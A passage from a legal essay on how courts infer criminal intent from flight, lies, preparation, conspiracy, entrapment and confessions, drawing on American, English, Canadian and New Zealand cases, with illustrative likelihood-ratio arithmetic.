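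Official decisions since the trials have not settled the matter. In January 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service declined to charge Letby over nine more babies because the evidence was insufficient, although the police had expected charges. An independent prosecutor later confirmed the decision for the six babies whose families had asked for a review. The decision concerned different children, so it neither supports nor undermines the convictions. In September, a judge who had led a public inquiry into the hospital found a "complete failure at all levels" to protect the babies, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. She took the convictions as her starting point and did not re-examine them.

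The Justice Gap's *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* shows that the CCRC received a preliminary application in February 2025 and more material throughout that year. The CCRC can send the case back to the Court of Appeal if new evidence or argument creates a real possibility that the judges would overturn a conviction, but it does not decide whether Letby is guilty. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that her lawyers asked for an urgent review in November over the information about Hindmarsh. The CCRC was still considering the case at that point, and the convictions stood.

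## Flight, concealment and lies after the event

Prosecutors also use what a defendant did after the event. Running away, hiding a body, giving a false name and lying to the police can suggest *consciousness of guilt*, an awareness of having done wrong. This evidence is usually better at showing that someone was involved in a crime than at showing what he intended. After PC Meehan fell from Jim Smith's car, Smith dumped the stolen scaffolding clips in a side street and then came back. Dumping the clips suggests that he knew they were stolen, but a thief who had killed a policeman by accident would have wanted to get rid of them too.

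### The four links in *Myers*

Most American federal courts analyse flight as a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, did in *United States v. Myers* (1977). According to Quimbee's *United States v. Myers*, a lone gunman robbed a bank in Florida, and the police suspected Larry Myers. About three weeks later, FBI agents followed his girlfriend to a shopping mall, but Myers left before they could arrest him. He and another man then robbed a bank in Pennsylvania, and he later fled from the FBI again.

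The court held that flight is evidence of guilt only as far as jurors can confidently draw four inferences:

- From the behaviour to flight. At the mall, an unidentified man had run towards Myers, and many people would hurry away from a stranger who did that.
- From flight to consciousness of guilt. People sometimes run because they are afraid of the police or of taking the blame for someone else's crime.
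- From consciousness of guilt to consciousness of guilt about the crime charged. By the time of the later flight, Myers knew that the police also wanted him for the Pennsylvania robbery. As Martin explains in *R. v. White and Côté* (1997), a comment on a Canadian murder case, the court therefore gave that flight no weight on the Florida charge.
- From consciousness of guilt about that crime to actual guilt. A careful driver who kills a child that ran into the road may be convinced he has committed a crime when he has not.

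The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, wants each link to be "sturdily supported", but the final conclusion can still be doubtful when every link is fairly well supported. If a juror is 80 per cent confident of each of the four inferences, assuming the earlier ones are right, the probability that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent.

The product of the four links, 41 per cent, is not the probability that the defendant is guilty. The other 59 per cent includes guilty people who ran for a different reason, such as a bank robber who fled because he had drugs in his pocket. The product also leaves out the rest of the evidence and, most importantly, how often innocent people run. The likelihood ratio includes how often innocent people run. If 40 in 100 guilty people would flee in the circumstances and 10 in 100 innocent people would, the ratio is 4,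 which would raise a 50 per cent probability of guilt to 80 per cent. The four links are most useful for listing reasons why an innocent person, or a person guilty of something else, might have done the same thing.

### Which crime the suspect was running from

In *United States v. Jackson* (1978), the evidence did not adequately link the defendant's flight to the particular crime. In November 1976, a man sold 20 grams of a heroin mixture to an undercover agent in a parked car. The prosecution said that Jerome Jackson had arranged the meeting and stood beside the car looking around. On 17 February 1977, federal agents knocked on Jackson's front door and announced themselves. He ran out of the back door wearing only his pants, and later testified that he was going to walk his dog.

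Judge Pell (1978), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Jackson*, did not believe the story about the dog and accepted that Jackson had tried to flee. But more than three months had passed since the sale, during which the undercover agent had repeatedly asked Jackson for a pound of heroin and he had replied that he was working on it. Nothing in the record suggested that he knew he was wanted for the sale, and he might have been afraid of the police for some other reason.

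The court reversed the conviction, partly because the prosecutor brought up the defendant's flight five times in her closing argument. She asked, "Why was he high-tailing it if he didn't do anything?" The question was misleading because the jurors had to decide whether the defendant had taken part in one particular sale, not whether he had ever done anything wrong.

A long delay matters less if the suspect knows that he is wanted for the crime. If he does not know, courts look for an immediate reaction, which the *Myers* court compared to flinching. In *State v. Reyes*, a Rhode Island case, a witness heard shots and turned to see Elvidio Reyes standing over Gregory Frias, who had slapped Reyes earlier that day. Reyes left at once. Around noon he arrived at a friend's home, said someone was chasing him, asked to borrow clothes, cried, vomited in the bathtub and offered a visitor gas money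 for a ride. Justice Flanders found that this behaviour satisfied all four links.

Reyes's crying and vomiting are strong evidence that he had just shot Frias. But the jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and a man who fired in a moment of rage might also cry and vomit. The two bullet wounds in Frias's back are much better evidence of whether Reyes meant to kill him.

Sometimes a suspect has several crimes to run from, but one explains the flight better than the others. In the case Martin discusses, a jury had convicted two friends, Richard White and Yves Côté, of murdering a man near Ottawa. They left the city within about a day of the body being found, and fled from police in September. Their lawyers pointed out that White had violated his parole and that both men admitted two bank robberies. The Ontario Court of Appeal held in 1996 that the jury could still use the evidence of flight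 because murder is a stronger motive to flee. The timing also helped the prosecution, since the men had left Ottawa before the first robbery, and fear of arrest for the robberies could therefore explain only why they ran in September.

### Evidence of guilt without its degree

Flight creates a different problem when the defendant admits that he caused the harm. In *Gudmondson v. The King* (1933), a Canadian driver failed to stop and help the people injured in a collision. His departure showed that he knew about the collision, but prosecutors had charged him with criminal negligence, which depended on how he had driven before it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the judge should have warned the jurors that the driver might have left in a panic.

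The same court turned this point into a rule in *R. v. Arcangioli* (1994). Giuseppe Arcangioli admitted punching a man in a group fight but said someone else had stabbed the man. He ran away, and so did everyone else in the fight. The court held that his flight could not help the jury decide between the punch and the stabbing. If a defendant admits one offence, and that offence and a more serious one would explain his conduct afterwards equally well, the judge should tell jurors that the conduct has no value in choosing between the two.

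The rule covers conduct with a likelihood ratio of 1. It is a good rule for *Arcangioli*, where other participants ran too, although they had stabbed nobody. But a person who has done something worse often has more reason to run, so "equally" is sometimes an exaggeration.

Canadian courts have since stopped treating such conduct as automatically useless for proving intent. The defendant in *R. v. White* (2011), a different man from the one in the Ottawa case, admitted an unlawful killing but said that his gun had gone off by accident. He had run immediately after the shot. Justice Rothstein thought that jurors could use his lack of hesitation as evidence of murder, because someone whose gun accidentally kills a person would normally show some shock. The distinction between running and running without hesitation makes sense in principle, but nobody had shown how people react in that situation.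 A man who has just shot a stranger has an obvious reason to leave quickly, whatever he intended.

The Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *R. v. Calnen* (2019) describes a case with stronger evidence. Paul Calnen said his partner, Ms. Jordan, had tried to punch him during an argument, fallen down the stairs and died. He hid her body in the woods, moved it more than once, burned it at two locations and put the partly burned remains in a lake. He said he had panicked and used crack cocaine. A jury convicted him of second-degree murder, which required proof that he intended to kill her or at least cause serious harm.

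Four of the five judges agreed that jurors could use Calnen's destruction of the body as evidence of that intent. If Jordan had died in a fall, her injuries would have supported his story, and he would have been destroying his best evidence. If he had stabbed her, her injuries would have shown it, which would have given him a reason to destroy the body. Justice Karakatsanis disagreed and would have limited any retrial to manslaughter.

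The majority's argument is much stronger against an accident than against manslaughter. A man who killed his partner with one angry blow, without meaning to injure her seriously, would also have had injuries to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100 murderers would go to such lengths, compared with 20 in 100 people guilty of manslaughter and 1 in 100 people whose partners died in a fall. Such behaviour would then be 30 times as likely after murder as after an accident, but only 1.5 times as likely after murder as after manslaughter. Jurors who reject the story about the stairs may easily overlook the comparison with manslaughter, especially if neither side's lawyer is arguing for it.

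Calnen's conduct could also have prejudiced the jurors as past misconduct does, since they might have thought that a man capable of burning his partner's body was capable of murdering her. Justice Sheilah Martin would have ordered a new trial because the judge had not warned the jurors against this reasoning. The majority restored the conviction, noting that Calnen's lawyer had not asked for a warning and had used the conduct to make his client's account seem more believable (Supreme Court of Canada, *Canada Supreme Court Reports*, 2019).

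Judges still had to instruct juries carefully after the decision. *Ontario Court of Appeal rules trial judge erred with after-the-fact conduct evidence* (Buckstein, 2023) describes the case of Brandon Ethier, who stabbed his roommate to death at a party and argued that he was guilty only of manslaughter. The Court of Appeal overturned his murder conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained how jurors could use his behaviour after the stabbing.

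### Lies

A lie can be better evidence than flight because it takes more thought. But people tell lies for many reasons, and the jury must first be satisfied that the statement was a lie at all. In *R v Lucas* (1981), the English Court of Appeal considered when a defendant's lie could support the testimony of an accomplice. Lord Lane, who later devised the virtual certainty direction in *Nedrick*, set four conditions:

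- The lie was deliberate, not a slip of memory.
- It concerned a material issue in the case.
- The defendant told it because he realised he was guilty and feared the truth. Judges should remind jurors that people also lie to bolster a true story, out of shame or to hide disgraceful behaviour from their families.
- Evidence from someone other than the accomplice, or the defendant's own admission, showed that the statement was false.

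English judges now also give a version of this direction in cases without accomplices where the prosecution relies on a lie. Jackson's story about his dog shows how difficult the condition about motive can be. The agents' testimony contradicted the story, which was probably a deliberate lie. But an innocent man in a panic might also have invented the dog because he feared the jury would not believe the real explanation.

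American courts similarly treat a false exculpatory statement, a lie a person tells to clear himself, as circumstantial evidence of consciousness of guilt. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Summitt* (2006) cites a mail fraud case that distinguishes this use from treating the lie as direct evidence of guilt. Massachusetts gives the defendant a right to explain to the jury why he lied.

Like flight, a lie may suggest that the accused committed a crime without showing which one. In *R. v. Wiltse* (1994), two men charged with first-degree murder had given false alibis. Wiltse admitted manslaughter, and the Ontario Court of Appeal held that his false alibi could not help to prove murder, because someone guilty only of manslaughter would also have a reason to give one.

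Jurors can also reason in a circle. Suppose a witness says she saw the defendant at a robbery, and he says he was at home. If the jurors believe her, they must think his alibi is false. If they then count the false alibi as further evidence against him, they count her testimony twice. Evidence that the defendant asked his brother to say he was at home would be different, because it suggests, independently of her identification, that he invented the alibi.

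Canadian courts distinguish an alibi that jurors merely disbelieve from one that the defendant made up. According to Criminal Law Notebook's *Post-Offence Conduct*, the prosecution needs independent evidence of fabrication, but this can come from the circumstances of the statement, such as striking inconsistencies between two versions of the defendant's account.

Martin describes how circular reasoning helped the case against Guy Paul Morin, whom a Canadian jury wrongly convicted of murdering Christine Jessop, a child who lived next door. Morin had told police that when he saw their cars in her driveway, he predicted that she was "gone". Prosecutors listed the remark as a sign of guilt, but neighbours often speculate when a child goes missing, so it seems sinister only to someone who already suspects him. He also told an undercover officer in his cell, "I red rum the innocent" ("red rum"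 is "murder" spelled backwards), and later explained it as sarcasm. DNA evidence cleared him in 1995. A year later, the Ontario Court of Appeal still described his statements to the officer as "clearly" evidence of consciousness of guilt.

### Why innocent people run

The U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *Alberty v. United States* (1896) that innocent people sometimes flee because they fear arrest or do not want to be witnesses. Others may flee because they have an unpaid fine or an immigration problem, because they are carrying a small amount of drugs, or because of how the police have treated them in the past.

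In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), a black man named Jimmy Warren ran from Boston police, who were looking for break-in suspects with only a vague description. They caught him, found a gun nearby and charged him with possessing it illegally. Massachusetts's highest court overturned his conviction because the officers lacked sufficient grounds to stop him. It cited data showing that Boston police disproportionately stopped black men, and reasoned that a black man might run to avoid being stopped again rather than to hide a crime.

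The court was deciding whether the police could stop Warren, but its reasoning is also relevant to what a jury could infer from his flight. With the invented numbers used for *Myers*, if 30 in 100 innocent people in some group would run, rather than 10, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3. The Boston data do not give the real figure, because they show whom the police stopped, not how many innocent people ran. Jurors usually have to guess it, and those who have never been afraid of the police may guess too low.

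### Whether a special instruction helps

American judges disagree about how much to tell jurors about flight:

| Source | What jurors hear |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction at Jackson's trial | Flight creates no presumption of guilt, but "may tend to prove consciousness of guilt". Its weight depends on the motive and the circumstances. |
| Instruction that Pell preferred | Flight immediately after a crime or an accusation cannot establish guilt by itself, but jurors may consider it with the other evidence. |
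| *Consciousness of Guilt* (2024), the Massachusetts model | Innocent people may do such things or have guilty feelings. Jurors may infer guilt but need not, and cannot convict on this evidence alone. |
| Ninth Circuit's *3.18 Flight/Concealment of Identity* (2018) | Generally nothing specific, because the ordinary instruction on circumstantial evidence is enough. |

California judges need relatively little evidence to give a flight instruction. They can give one if a juror could reasonably infer that the defendant left the scene out of consciousness of guilt, according to a 2020 decision cited in Alexi's *Is it proper for a defendant to flee from the scene*.

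Martin argues that even a cautious instruction can make weak evidence seem important. The prosecution chooses some ambiguous behaviour and gives it a name such as "flight". The judge then discusses it separately under the heading "consciousness of guilt", which suggests to jurors that it deserves special attention. In *Summitt*, the defendant stayed indoors while his mother talked to the police at the door. He let them have his driver's license and looked at them through a window, yet the prosecutor told the jury that he "ran, and hid". The Colorado Supreme Court held that this was not evidence of flight, but upheld his convictions because the error was harmless.

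Some defence lawyers evidently share Martin's worry. The Massachusetts commentary notes that they may prefer no instruction to one full of warnings, because they do not want the judge to draw attention to the evidence. But if the judge says nothing, jurors may hear only the prosecutor's version, as they could have five times in *Jackson*. Martin offers no experiment showing which effect is larger. Her proposed separate hearing on whether to admit the evidence would avoid the dilemma in the weakest cases.

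When judges do admit evidence of flight, the most useful warning may be that a person guilty of a lesser crime might also have fled. None of the American instructions in the table includes this warning, though the Massachusetts model does warn that an innocent person might have fled. Jurors can probably think of innocent reasons for running without much help. They are less likely to notice that even if a defendant's flight convinces them he killed someone, it is almost no evidence that he meant to.

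## Preparation and agreement as evidence of purpose

A person's actions before a crime often reveal his intention better than his actions afterwards. A man who hides his partner's body may have killed her by accident, but if he dug the grave the day before she died, he was probably planning her death. Preparation matters most when the planned crime never happens. If police stop a man carrying a gun on the way to his wife's house, he has not harmed anyone and carrying the gun may be legal, so the case against him depends almost entirely on showing what he was going to do.

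### Why an attempt requires purpose

Courts usually require purpose for an attempted crime even when a less guilty state of mind would be enough for the completed one. The Supreme Court of Virginia applied this rule in *Thacker v. Commonwealth* (1922). John Thacker left a church festival drunk with two friends and came upon a tent where a Mrs Ratrie was camping with her children. The men asked to stay the night, and she turned them away. Thacker said he would shoot out the lamp in the tent, and fired three shots. One went through the head of her bed and just missed her and her baby. A jury convicted him of attempting to murder her, but the court reversed because the evidence fell far short of proving that he meant to kill her.

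If the bullet had killed Mrs Ratrie, Thacker might well have been guilty of murder, because murder includes some extremely reckless killings. The court quoted a textbook example of a man who recklessly throws a piece of wood from a roof onto a busy pavement. He is guilty of murder if it kills a passer-by, but not of attempted murder if it only bruises her.

This follows partly from the ordinary meaning of "attempt", since nobody tries to do something by accident. Legislatures can punish people for endangering others without claiming that they tried to kill. That addresses the objection that Thacker was equally reckless wherever the bullet went and escaped a murder charge by luck.

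The Model Penal Code defines attempt slightly more broadly than *Thacker*, because it also covers a person who believes that his act will cause the result but does not want it. Under the Code, a man who plants a bomb on a plane to destroy insured cargo, believing that the passengers will die, has attempted to murder them even if the bomb fails. Thacker would still not be guilty of attempted murder, because he expected to hit a lamp.

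Jurors can still infer purpose from how dangerous an act was. In *Secret v. Commonwealth* (2018), a man accused of attempted murder by arson relied on *Thacker* to argue that he had felt only general malevolence. The court that had decided *Thacker* rejected this argument, reasoning that everyone there would have burned but for a lucky escape.

### Four tests for an attempt

Purpose alone is not a crime, and preparation usually isn't either. *Crossing the Line into Crime* (Jacobs, 2011) explains that someone in the early stages of a plan may lack the resolve to carry it out, and the law leaves them room to change their mind. Judges and legislators have tried several tests for when preparation becomes criminal, and each requires different evidence.

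The strictest test for attempt requires the defendant to have done the last act. In *Regina v Eagleton* (1855), a baker contracted to supply bread to the poor of a parish, who gave him tickets in exchange for loaves. He gave them underweight loaves and handed in the tickets. The parish credited him but discovered the fraud before paying. Baron Parke upheld his conviction because obtaining the credit was "the last act, depending on himself". Someone who has done everything he needs to do has shown that he is serious. But as Jacobs points out, the last act in a shooting is likely to be pulling the trigger, and by then it is too late for the police to step in.

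The dangerous proximity test requires the defendant to have come very close to completing the crime. In *People v. Rizzo* (New York Court of Appeals, 1927), four men, two of them armed, planned to rob Charles Rao of a payroll of about $1,200. They drove to the bank and several building sites looking for him. Police followed them to a site in the Bronx and arrested all four after Charles Rizzo ran into the building. The court had "no doubt" that Rizzo intended to commit robbery if he got the chance, but it reversed his conviction because the men had not found anyone to rob. More proof of intent would not have helped the prosecution, which needed proof that Rao was there.

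Weisberg (2015) recounts in *The Story of Rizzo* that Rao arrived at the site after the arrests. Rizzo's guilt therefore depended on when Rao arrived, even though an earlier arrival would not have changed Rizzo's own plans or actions. The test also gives police a reason to delay an arrest until the victim is in danger. Another New York court, in *People v. Gormley*, indicated that it would have had "no hesitation" in upholding a similar conviction were it not for *Rizzo*.

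Sir John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, proposed that the conduct must be unambiguous on its face. In *R v Barker* (1924), Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, but the boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman intervened (New Zealand Herald, 1924). Barker admitted that he had intended to commit an offence. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts* quotes Salmond's test, under which such an admission is not enough because the acts must themselves "declare and proclaim the guilty purpose". The court still upheld Barker's conviction. The sentencing judge called the offence "purely technical" and gave him a year's probation, the newspaper reported in *A Technical Offence* (1924).

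Section 5.01 of the Model Penal Code requires a substantial step towards the crime that is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". Its examples include lying in wait, searching for the victim, scouting the location and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. The conduct must support other evidence of purpose, such as a confession, but need not prove purpose by itself. Colorado's version, quoted in *People v. Lehnert*, requires conduct that corroborates the *firmness* of the purpose. This addition is useful because many people sincerely intend things they never do.

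Because the Code allows conviction at an early stage, it also gives a defence to someone who voluntarily and completely abandons the plan. The defence covers a would-be robber who goes home out of shame, but not one who leaves because he has noticed a police car.

### One robbery under the four tests

The table applies each test to the Bronx robbery, with three invented stages added after the point at which the police actually intervened.

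| What the men have done | Substantial step | Dangerous proximity | Salmond's test | Last act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed on a plan, put false plates on a stolen car and set off with guns | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Driven from site to site looking for Rao and asked at the bank about the payroll | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seen Rao with the money and walked up to him | Yes | Yes | No | No |
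| Drawn their guns | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Pointed the guns at him and demanded the payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Salmond's test is uncertain at the fourth stage because drawing a gun shows that *some* crime is coming, but it might be murder or kidnapping. A strict judge could find the test unmet until the men demand money. The men were actually arrested at the second stage. Weisberg thinks that under the Code, a jury that heard their confessions would probably have convicted them, and an appeal would almost surely have failed.

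Which test is harder to meet can depend on the crime. The baker in *Eagleton* had done his last act when he obtained the credit. But an honest baker would also hand in his tickets, and underweight loaves can be a mistake, so a court applying Salmond's test might have acquitted him.

### Why New Zealand abandoned Salmond's test

The test worked badly in *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955). A man who had climbed into someone else's car admitted that he was there to steal the battery, but the court held that he was not guilty of attempted theft because his conduct was ambiguous. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a 1960 note on New Zealand law, objects that the test confuses how clearly a person's acts reveal his intention with how far he has progressed toward the crime. His intention can remain the same from the moment he decides to commit the crime until he completes it, so its clarity is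 a poor measure of his progress.

New Zealand's Parliament abolished the unequivocal-act test in 1961. Under section 72 of the Crimes Act, an act closely enough connected with the intended offence can be an attempt "whether or not there was any act unequivocally showing the intent".

Jacobs notes that the test was easy to apply and protected the public from the alarm that openly criminal behaviour causes. It also often matched the point at which police without inside information would intervene. Jacobs criticises the test for restricting the value of confessions, but the facts of *Rizzo* suggest that this could be a merit. Weisberg reports that officers admitted hitting Rizzo with a blackjack and one of his companions with the butt of a gun before the men gave their statements. One officer agreed that, until the arrests, the men had done nothing towards a hold-up except ride in a car and,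 in one case, enter an unfinished building. If attempt depends mainly on intention, police have a strong reason to get a confession by whatever means they can.

The Code's corroboration requirement deals with this danger better than Salmond's test does. Under the Code, a court cannot convict a man on his confession alone if he has done nothing suspicious. But the battery thief would be less likely to escape conviction than under Salmond's test, because the Code lists unlawful entry of a vehicle among its examples of a substantial step.

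New Zealand's judges have since moved much further from Salmond. *Criminal Attempts* (Briggs, 2018) describes *R v Wilcox* (1982), where police stopped a group with balaclavas and loaded air rifles a mile from the post office they planned to rob. The Court of Appeal held that this was only preparation, and assessed what the men had done separately from what they intended. In *R v Harpur* (2010), the same court decided that *Wilcox* was wrong and that strong evidence of intent can help make a more remote act an attempt.

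*Johnston v R* shows the risk in this approach. A father found Johnston in his backyard one evening, a few metres from the outbuilding where his 16-year-old daughter slept. Johnston said he had come to commit burglary. To prove that he intended to rape the girl, prosecutors relied partly on two earlier convictions for sexual violation and on what he had told a fellow prisoner and a flatmate about teenage girls. The courts held that if he had that intention, he was effectively lying in wait for her, which was enough for an attempt. The result may well be right, but the evidence of his past helped to prove the intention that made an ambiguous trespass count as attempted rape. If jurors gave that evidence too much weight, his conduct in the yard would not have shown them their mistake.

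### Inferring an agreement

Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the tests for attempt by charging conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. The Bronx robbers had plainly made such an agreement. But conspiracy was only a misdemeanor in New York at the time, and Weisberg thinks this is probably why the prosecutor did not charge it.

Conspirators rarely write down their agreement, so jurors often have to infer it from coordinated conduct. Coordination is good evidence of an agreement only if it would be unlikely without one. If ten drivers brake at once, for example, they have probably all seen the same red light. Complementary conduct is usually better evidence of an agreement than identical conduct. In the Bronx, Anthony Dorio drove the stolen car, two other men carried guns, and Rizzo knew what the payroll man looked like. None of these contributions was much use for a robbery without the others.

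Identical conduct can also indicate an agreement if acting alone would be foolish. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a competition case, a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions on rival cinemas. A distributor that did so alone risked losing business to the other seven, but the distributors largely complied. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had agreed to act together.

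Even when a group has clearly agreed to commit a crime, the prosecution must prove that each defendant joined the agreement. Rizzo claimed that he went along to collect $77 in unpaid wages. The guns and false plates show what the others were planning, but they do little to disprove his claim. His question at the bank about the payroll is better evidence against it, although he said he had gone there to ask about his brother, who worked as a paymaster.

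### When a supplier's knowledge becomes purpose

A shopkeeper who sells sugar to a man he knows is making illegal whiskey helps the crime without necessarily caring whether it succeeds. Weisberg contrasts two American appeals judges who disagreed about whether such people are accomplices. In 1938, Learned Hand required that the helper want the crime to succeed, which a financial stake would most obviously show. In 1940, John Parker required only that the helper know the help made success more likely.

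The same problem arises in conspiracy cases. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing how the goods would be used did not by itself make the sellers part of the distillers' conspiracy. The evidence did not show that the sellers knew of the conspiracy, let alone that they had joined it.

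In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court reached the opposite result for a mail-order drug company that supplied morphine to a small-town South Carolina doctor. By the end, he was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for about 400 average doses a day. The company offered discounts for large orders, and federal officials had already warned it that doctors convicted of drug offences were using it as a source. Morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted drug, so an enormous order was much harder to explain innocently. The Court thought the company had gone beyond indifference and was encouraging the illegal sales.

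A California appeal court turned these ideas into a test in *People v. Lauria* (1967). Lauria ran a telephone answering service and admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that jurors may infer from a supplier's knowledge that he intends to further the crime in several situations:

- He has a stake in it, for instance because he charges criminals inflated prices.
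- His goods or services have no legitimate use.
- The customer buys far more than any lawful business would need, or illegal customers make up a large share of the supplier's trade.

None of these factors applied to Lauria, and the court upheld the dismissal of the conspiracy charge. The factors are sensible because an indifferent supplier would rarely meet them. For example, a supplier who charges prostitutes the same as plumbers presumably doesn't care which of them he serves.

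The court also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough for a serious crime, such as collecting a ransom or distributing heroin. This is harder to defend as an inference about purpose, because someone who takes messages for a heroin dealer may be as indifferent to the dealer's business as he is to a prostitute's. The better argument is that people have a duty not to help with very serious crimes, whether or not they want them to succeed, but that argument changes the mental state the crime requires and doesn't show that the defendant acted with purpose.

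### Undercover operations

Undercover officers can arrest people before anyone gets hurt, but they also influence the conduct that prosecutors later use as evidence. In American federal courts, a defendant can claim entrapment if the government induced him to commit the crime. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was already predisposed to commit it. To do so, prosecutors can introduce much of the character evidence that judges usually exclude, since past crimes are an obvious way to show what he was willing to do before the police approached him.

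The defendant in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a Nebraska farmer, had legally bought two magazines of a kind that Congress soon outlawed as child pornography. Over the next 26 months, government agents wrote to him in the name of five invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal. Some of the letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. The agents eventually offered him illegal material, and he ordered some. When they searched his house, they found nothing else to suggest that he collected it.

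The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Keith Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. Justice White thought that Jacobson's earlier purchase showed little about whether he would break the law, because many people obey laws they dislike. The prosecution could not show that his willingness to place the later order was independent of the government's campaign. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, answered that agents had offered him illegal material only twice, and that he had ordered it both times.

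Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds are 10 to 1 against a man on the agents' mailing list being inclined to buy illegal material. If 80 in 100 inclined men would accept a single plain offer, compared with 1 in 100 others, an order has a likelihood ratio of 80 and raises the probability that the man was inclined from 9 to 89 per cent. If two years of persuasion would lead 20 in 100 of the others to accept, and still 80 in 100 inclined men, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability rises to only 29 per cent. O'Connor was right that the defendant accepted readily, but quick acceptance after a long campaign is much weaker evidence of inclination than quick acceptance at the start.

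The operation in *Harpur* is easier to defend because Harpur's messages had revealed what he wanted before the police supplied the opportunity. Briggs recounts that Harpur had sent a woman messages and a video indicating that he was involved in abusing children. She then arranged a meeting under police guidance and said she would bring two young relatives, who did not exist.

English law has no defence of entrapment. Under *R v Looseley* (2001), a judge can stop the prosecution if the police went beyond offering an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime. The test is whether the police behaved properly, but their behaviour also affects how much the defendant's response reveals about him.

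### Preparation for terrorism

Some legislatures have made preparation a crime where waiting would be too dangerous. Section 5 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism, if the person intends to commit such an act or help someone else do so. Buying a rucksack could be enough if the buyer planned to put a bomb in it. The section does not require the conduct to be close to the attack or to corroborate the intention, so a conviction depends almost entirely on the evidence of what the person meant to do.

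Briggs considers a general offence of preparation, with lower penalties than attempt. It would more accurately describe what people like Harpur had done, but courts would then have to decide where preparation begins. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, suggested such an offence in 2007 and dropped the idea two years later.

Mohammad Farooq's case shows that the purpose of a planned attack can be in doubt even when the preparation is clear. In January 2023, police arrested him outside the Leeds hospital where he worked, with a homemade pressure-cooker bomb. A patient had talked him out of using it. His change of mind would matter under a rule that excuses voluntary abandonment, but the section 5 offence was already complete. Farooq admitted explosives and firearms offences but denied preparing for terrorism, and his lawyer said he was acting on a grudge against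 colleagues.

The bomb was powerful evidence that he had planned to kill people, but a man with a grudge might also have built one. Prosecutors also showed that he had visited RAF Menwith Hill, a base in Yorkshire used by American forces, which they said was his original target. This evidence distinguished the two explanations much better, because a grudge against hospital staff is no reason to scout a military base. The jury convicted him in July 2024.

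## Confessions and what they show about intent

Prosecutors can sometimes rely on a defendant's own account of his purpose instead of inferring it from evidence such as a homemade bomb or a sawn-off gun. An admission of intent seems like strong evidence because the suspect knows his own mind better than any witness could, and people rarely say things that might send them to prison for life unless they are true. But it can be unreliable after hours of questioning, because the suspect may only be repeating what detectives told him he must have been thinking, and may believe that agreeing with them is the quickest way to get home.

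Statements about intent are also harder to check than statements about acts. If a man says he threw the knife into a canal, divers can look for it, and if he says he planned the killing for a week, detectives can look for messages and receipts. But if he says he was furious when he struck the blow, investigators usually have nothing to look for.

Under the *corpus delicti* ("body of the crime") rule, many American courts require prosecutors to produce some evidence of a crime besides a confession. An early case from Vermont shows why the rule is useful. In 1819, the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn confessed under pressure to killing their brother-in-law, Russell Colvin, and a court sentenced them to death. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on false confessions, recounts that Stephen was waiting to hang when Colvin turned up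 alive in another state.

The rule seldom protects a suspect who falsely admits a guilty state of mind, because prosecutors can usually satisfy it with evidence of a death that looks like a crime. If Woolmington had told the police that he went to the house to kill Violet, her gunshot wound would probably have been enough to satisfy the rule, even though an accidental shot could have caused the same wound.

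### Three kinds of false confession

Psychologists usually sort false confessions into three kinds, following a scheme that Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman proposed in 1985:

- Voluntary. The person confesses without any pressure from the police. About 200 people claimed to have kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son in 1932. Some such people want attention or punishment, but the most common motive may be to protect someone else. In one study, 17 per cent of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they did it to protect somebody. The interrogation does little more than give them the opportunity.
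- Compliant. The suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to end the questioning or to gain something, such as sleep or a chance to go home. After long interrogations in 1989, five teenagers confessed to taking part in an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each played down his own role and expected the police to release him. Juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.
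- Internalised. The suspect comes to believe that he may have committed the crime, usually after detectives claim to have conclusive evidence. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother beaten to death in 1973. Detectives told him that he had failed an infallible lie detector test. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", and eventually he described slashing her throat with a razor.

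Reilly's words show why an internalised confession is such poor evidence of intent. He was inferring his own guilt from what the detectives told him, much as a juror would, so his confession had none of the special authority of a person reporting his own thoughts.

The most influential American interrogation method, the Reid technique, starts with an interview in which a detective judges whether the suspect is lying. If the detective thinks so, he accuses the suspect with complete confidence, cuts off his denials and may cite evidence that does not exist. He then offers sympathy and moral excuses. The first stage is weak because, according to Kassin and colleagues, ordinary people detect lies with only about 54 per cent accuracy, and neither training nor experience significantly improves this. Detectives who rely on this judgement will therefore interrogate some innocent people while feeling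 sure they are guilty.

Innocent people are also more willing to talk. In an experiment that Kassin and Gudjonsson (2005) describe, a mock detective questioned students about a staged theft of $100. Of the innocent students, 81 per cent waived their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36 per cent of the guilty ones. Many of the innocent students explained that they had nothing to hide.

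### An accident or a plan

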